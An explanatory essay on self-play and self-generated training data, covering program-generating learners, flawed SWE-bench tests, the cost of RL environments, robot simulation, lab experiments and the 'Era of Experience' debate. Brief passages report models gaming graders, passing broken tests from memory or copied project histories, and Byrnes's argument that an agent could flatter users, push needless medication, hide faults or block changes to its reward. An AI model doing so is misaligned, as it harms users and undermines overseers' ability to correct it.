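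The researchers have not tested whether these particular sequences help the learner, but they found that the generator's programs as a whole became better training material during the run. New learners trained on later programs predicted text, audio and images better than those trained on earlier ones, and the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, also rose.

### Learning a rule from examples

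A learner that has never seen English can predict it only by picking up patterns from the passage in front of it. This ability to learn from the input without any change to the weights is called in-context learning. Cowsik and colleagues tested it with six small tasks. In the addition task, the learner might see

0, 12, 30, 42, 0, 7, 5, 12, 0, 20, 9, ?

where each 0 marks a new example and the right answer is 29. With enough examples, the learner reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, looking up pairs it had seen earlier, and tracking a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It also learned to add two numbers and to pick the largest or smallest of several.

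The model's answers on the addition task changed in stages. At first it gave bytes that were common in its training data, and then it copied numbers from the examples. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight, the first four as well. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of such learning. Those trained on grammars were good at looking up pairs but weak at the other five tasks.

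### Universal structure and contingent information

To explain how program output can help with natural data, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, such as which city is the capital of France or which letters are common in English. They propose that the loss depends on both:

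L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters in the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. Each of the last three terms shrinks as its resource grows, so more of one resource cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The constants A, B and C and the three exponents have to be estimated from experiments.

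Natural text increases both D_c and D_u, whereas self-play increases only D_u. If the amount of universal structure grows as T^η, where T is training time, the last term falls as 1/T^(γη), which is the power law observed in the experiments. The contingent term stays constant and raises the floor. That term would be infinite for a model with no contingent information, so the formula can only be an approximation.

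More computation can't supply contingent facts, such as which city is the capital of France. No program's output depends on that fact, so running more programs can't reveal it. The learner may pick it up from a passage that mentions it, but that passage is natural data.

Because the self-play exponents resemble those of ordinary pretraining, the researchers cautiously suggest that much of the benefit of more natural data may come from universal structure. This inference is weak because the resemblance could be a coincidence. The self-play exponent depends on how fast the generator produces structure, while the ordinary one depends on how fast natural data supply it.

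### The distance from practical pretraining

Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, says in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* that the work disproved the assumption that a model needs enormous amounts of real-world data before it can learn anything useful. Bloem's earlier results were already evidence against that assumption. Levine also calls the work "a proof of concept involving small models". DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, has about 27,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

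Training on generated data first and natural data afterwards would be more practical. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a 24-million-parameter model. The self-play version needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for the version that started from random weights. For audio, it needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million. By the end, the two versions' losses had moved much closer together. The comparison leaves out the self-play training itself, which the researchers regard as a one-time step that many later runs can share. If the self-play run used its full 34 billion tokens, about 200 later runs would have to save this much to offset the learner's training alone.

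*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) counted the computation used in the synthetic stage and found that the stage's advantage disappeared. It tested fixed sources of synthetic data, including nested brackets and cellular automata whose update rules were random neural networks. When total computation was equal, starting on synthetic data never gave a lower loss on text than using text throughout. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, when the alternative was training on the same text repeatedly, and also for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

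When the synthetic stage was not counted toward the training budget, it helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. Some earlier gains may also have come from a weak comparison. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on cellular automata first, then changed the scale of the random initial weights. This improved the text-only model by 9.0% and closed the gap. They also found that models soon lost their skill at the synthetic data once text training began. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this but brought no significant gain on text.

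None of their synthetic data came from self-play, and a generator that adapts to the learner might do better, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it will. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes a result by Li and Teng about networks that fall short of an ideal universal predictor by a small average amount, η. For a data source whose shortest description takes K bits, the total error can be on the order of K + η · 2^K. With η = 0.001 and K = 30, the second term is about a million. The error can be this large because such a source may supply only about one in 2^K of the training sequences, so mistakes confined to it hardly affect the average. A generator can produce useful programs much more often, but without natural data to guide it, it may favour sources that have little in common with English.

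A larger experiment would first have to show that the power law continues well beyond 25 million parameters and 4,096 tokens of context. Self-play would then have to outperform training on natural text with the same amount of computation, including repeated passes over the text, and keep its lead past a billion tokens. Cowsik and colleagues think that reaching larger scales may require a richer programming language that lets the generator build new programs from parts it has already found useful.

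## The human work that remains in each domain

For a board game, people now have to supply little more than the rules. They have to supply more in other fields, and the table shows who typically provided each part of the training set in 2025 and 2026. The table leaves out pretraining, which uses human writing in nearly every domain below the first row.

| Domain | Tasks | Demonstrations | Judgements | Environment |
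|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Self-play | The program's own search | The rules | The rules, in code |
| Formal proof | Human problems, translated and varied by models | Human proofs at first, then the model's own | Proof checker | Lean and its library, written by people |
| Answer-checked mathematics | Exams, contests and some models | The model | Human answer keys, or a majority vote | None needed |
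| Competitive programming | Contest sites and some models | The model | Test cases from contests or models | A compiler or interpreter |
| Software engineering | Project histories, contractors, or models that plant bugs | The model, sometimes with human examples | Tests written by developers | Real projects, installed so that they run |
| Computer use | Contractors and some models | Successful attempts by models or people | Scripts that check the end state, or rubrics | Copies of websites and applications |
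| Robotics | Engineers | Practice in simulation, or people guiding the robot | Hand-written rewards and sensors | A physics simulator, then the robot |
| Laboratory science | Scientists and some models | Published research | Measurements | A physical laboratory |
| Open-ended writing | Users, contractors and models | People and models | Human preferences, rubrics and model judges | None needed |

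In the first two rows, a single program checks every attempt at every task. In the rows below, most tasks need their own check. This may be just one number for a mathematics question, but for a software bug it is a set of tests, which somebody has to write and which can contain mistakes.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past repairs to 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. A model receives the problem report and the code from before the repair. It passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests that came with the developers' solution. Many of the original tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. Of those tasks, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

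The human reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified still missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

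In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three problems, but its description covers only the third.

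Such tests would harm training as well as measurement. If a model makes 16 attempts at the diagram task and 8 work, but only 2 of those happen to use the expected name, GRPO gives those 2 an advantage of 2.65. The other 6 working solutions get −0.38, the same as the 8 that don't work, so the model learns to guess names.

Automatic filters do not catch this. Kourabi and Patel (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, 2026) describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which they expect resembles those inside the large AI companies. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ends with 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. For each task, the pipeline confirms that some tests fail before the developers' repair and pass after it. The diagram task would meet this condition because the developers' repair contains the function that the tests import.

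After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the filter may have missed some broken ones.

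If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This was the flaw the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In training, a lax test does more damage than a strict one because it rewards unfinished work.

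A model may also pass a broken test from memory. In the first audit, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that it had learned from the project's release notes, which the tests required but the task description omitted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

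Both audits concern benchmarks, and the private tasks that companies train on may be better or worse. OpenAI also points out that the developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. But training sets built from GitHub tasks use tests written for the same purpose.

### The price of tasks and environments

AI companies publish little about what they pay for training environments. The best public estimates come from Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter. The prices are rough and may favour the sellers, since some of these people sell environments.

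| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its automatic check | $200 to $2,000, rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $5 million and $49 million, which explains why automatic pipelines are appealing despite their faults.

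Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on environments, according to The Information. That is still far below the cost of computing, which Barber and Denain illustrate with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. For a single task, however, the two costs are similar. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run and $2,400 for five runs. Mechanize sells environments and wants customers to spend more on each task, and a company running its own model might pay less per token. Even so, saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if a bad check then wastes $2,400 of computation.

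Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that now specialise in this work, almost all with fewer than 20 employees. Engineers build the software, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks for their fields. These experts also decide what earns a reward and sometimes write the expected solution, so part of the old dataset work remains. Their contracts usually last at least three months.

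Build times are harder to find than prices, though AppWorld's data is known to have taken five months of work. According to Liu and colleagues' Explorer-Zero paper, tasks for such environments are slow to write because the designer has to know what the environment's current state allows, choose a worthwhile change to it, and define a check that a model can't cheat. RLVE, a research project that Liu and colleagues compared with SPADE, engineered 400 environments by hand.

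The people Barber and Denain interviewed named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Finding experts is fairly easy, but someone has to manage them, make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work, and check the results. A grader seldom works the first time, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and a second person may have to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

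Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One researcher suggested replacing a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A Go program's opponent improves as the program does, without human labour, whereas a company that buys its tasks has to keep buying harder ones.

For computer use, the environment is a large part of the expense. An agent learning to shop on a real website would place real orders, and prices would change between attempts. The site's owner might also object, as Amazon does, which blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity over its shopping tool. A copy of the site avoids these problems and can restart from the same state each time. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, they would come to several million dollars, though OpenAI can reuse them for later models. But a copy is useful only if it behaves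 like the original, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many are full of bugs.

### Practice in a simulator, then on a robot

Robotics has the same difficulty with copies, and physics is harder to copy than a website. Because real robots practise slowly and break things, engineers train them in a simulator first. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and the simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so it can calculate the reward.

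Policies trained in simulation can fail on the real machine because simulators are least accurate where surfaces slide, bend or stick, as they do when a hand holds an object. A policy can learn to depend on a simulated friction that no real material has. One remedy is domain randomization, in which the simulator changes friction, weight, size and lighting between practice sessions so that the policy has to work under many conditions. Engineers hope that real conditions will fall within that range.

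In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used this method to train a policy to control a robot hand. The training program automatically widened the range of conditions whenever the policy performed well in the current one, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Training required no recordings of human hands, but people built the simulated hand and cube and wrote the rewards. An existing algorithm determined which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them.

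On the real hand, the policy completed 60% of attempts at a moderately scrambled cube, which needed 15 turns, but only 20% at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. An attempt failed if the hand dropped the cube or ran out of time. Errors add up quickly over a long task. If every turn is equally likely to succeed, a 60% chance over 15 turns implies about 96.7% per turn, and 26 such turns would all succeed about 41% of the time. The hand did worse than that, but these rates come from only ten attempts, so chance could explain the difference.

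Judging success on the real robot required sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned, a measurement the simulator provides without sensors. No such sensor exists for folding laundry, and a person has to decide what counts as finished.

### Experiments take their own time

In laboratory science, an experiment is a verifier that nobody can dispute in principle, because it shows what a material or a cell does, but running one is slow. Kourabi and Patel say that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. By contrast, a model can try a coding task 64 times for very little money.

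A learning loop that depends on experiments has to wait for their results. Suppose a model needs one hour to design an experiment and the experiment takes three days. A full round lasts 73 hours. Even a model that designed experiments instantly would need 72, which allows at most about 120 rounds a year. Running 100 experiments side by side produces 100 results every three days, but none of those experiments can build on the others' results.

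Present training methods are poorly suited to domains where answers must be checked by experiment. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait one day for experiments, the run would last more than 28 years. At $100 per experiment, judging its 5.3 million answers would cost $530 million.

Researchers can reduce the number of experiments they need in several ways. They can first test ideas in simulators, from crude to detailed, and send only the most promising to the laboratory, as Periodic Labs, a company building a large laboratory to produce training data, plans to do. They can also reward individual steps of a long experiment, usually by scoring them against a written rubric. This gives quicker feedback, but the rubric reflects somebody's opinion of a good step, so part of the judgement no longer comes from experimental results. Retraining on old results also helps,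 as it did for MuZero Reanalyze.

Data from past experiments can replace some new ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and collected in the Protein Data Bank. In many other areas, published results contradict each other even on basic questions, so companies such as Medra want to build robotic laboratories whose main product is reliable data. Robots can work at night and repeat a procedure more consistently than people, but they can't make a cell culture grow much faster.

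### The argument for an era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that such obstacles will not stop experience from overtaking human data. They expect agents to learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the consequences, over months or years instead of in short conversations.

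"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that the human data that could still improve a strong model will soon run out, and that any fixed method of generating more will become too easy as the model improves. Experience, it argues, changes with the learner, because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. Its main example is AlphaProof, which began with around 100,000 human proofs, written over many years, and by the paper's account generated 100 million more.

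The other part concerns judgements. If an expert rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it, the agent can't discover a better recipe whose quality the expert fails to recognise. Silver and Sutton call this reliance on "human prejudgement" and want rewards based on consequences, such as whether people liked the cake, how a student did in an exam, or how strong a material was. People can still provide such rewards, as long as they report what happened to them instead of predicting it.

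Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators did not succeed on real-world problems, which are open-ended and have rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose a neural network that combines signals from the world into a reward suited to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of learning.

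The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to write rewards that make them do what people want. One reason he gives in *Foom & Doom 2* is that people can instruct a language model in ordinary language but have to write a reward function in code. That code rewards whatever it measures, so a fitness agent could lower its user's resting heart rate by recommending unnecessary medication and raise the user's reported satisfaction by flattery.

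Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection. They argue that people can correct a faulty reward when they notice problems, much as managers revise a target that employees have learned to game, but admit that this isn't guaranteed to work. Byrnes thinks this cycle of observing and adjusting will eventually fail catastrophically. It works when developers can see the fault and still change the agent, so it would fail if a capable agent hid the fault to get more reward or prevented changes to its reward.

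The evidence so far supports Silver and Sutton's claim about supply better than their claim about rewards. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model, which they also cite, learned in fields where a program could check the result. The SWE-bench audits support a modest version of Byrnes's objection. Even for a task as narrow as a single software repair, thousands of expert reviews failed to produce tests that accepted correct work and rejected the rest. Goals such as health or a good education are much harder to write down.

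### Weeks of training after years of preparation

Reports of self-play usually give the length of the training run, which starts only after the slowest part, the preparation, is finished. AlphaGo Zero needed little preparation because the rules of Go are short and easy to program, but preparation took much longer in other domains.

| System or method | Training | What people had already made |
|---|---|---|
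| AlphaGo Zero | 3 or 40 days | The rules of Go in code |
| AlphaStar | 44 days of league play | StarCraft II, on sale since 2010, and 971,000 recorded games |
| AlphaProof | Main run equal to 4,000 chips for 20 days | Mathlib, under construction since 2017 |
| Self-play on software bugs | Varies | Projects and tests built up over many years; Django, one of SWE-bench's 12, has been public since 2005 |

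AI researchers got most of this preparation for free, because other people had already done it for their own reasons. Mathematicians wanted a library of checked proofs, and Django's developers wanted a working web framework. In fields where no one has done this work, AI researchers have to pay for it, for example by buying copied websites or building robotic laboratories.

Whether self-generated data removes the dataset bottleneck or only moves it depends mostly on how the human work grows with the number of tasks. If building the environment and verifier costs F and each new task costs a further c in human labour, then n tasks cost

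F + c · n

Once the rules of Go are in code, generating more games takes no further human work, whether the total is one game or 29 million, so training no longer depends on a dataset of human games. Formal proof needs little additional human work for competition problems, but it needs more in research mathematics, where people still have to define new concepts in Lean.

For tasks that contractors write, c is between $200 and $2,000, and the bottleneck has moved from writing solutions to writing checks. This can still be worthwhile, because a written solution gives a model one demonstration, while a check scores many attempts. Under Mechanize's assumptions, a check scores 64 attempts in each of five runs, or 320 in total, so a $2,000 task works out to $6.25 per attempt. Systems that plant bugs or write environments lower c further, provided their checks are sound.

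In a laboratory, a scientist may define the task and the measurement once, but the hundredth attempt uses as much material and takes as many days as the first.
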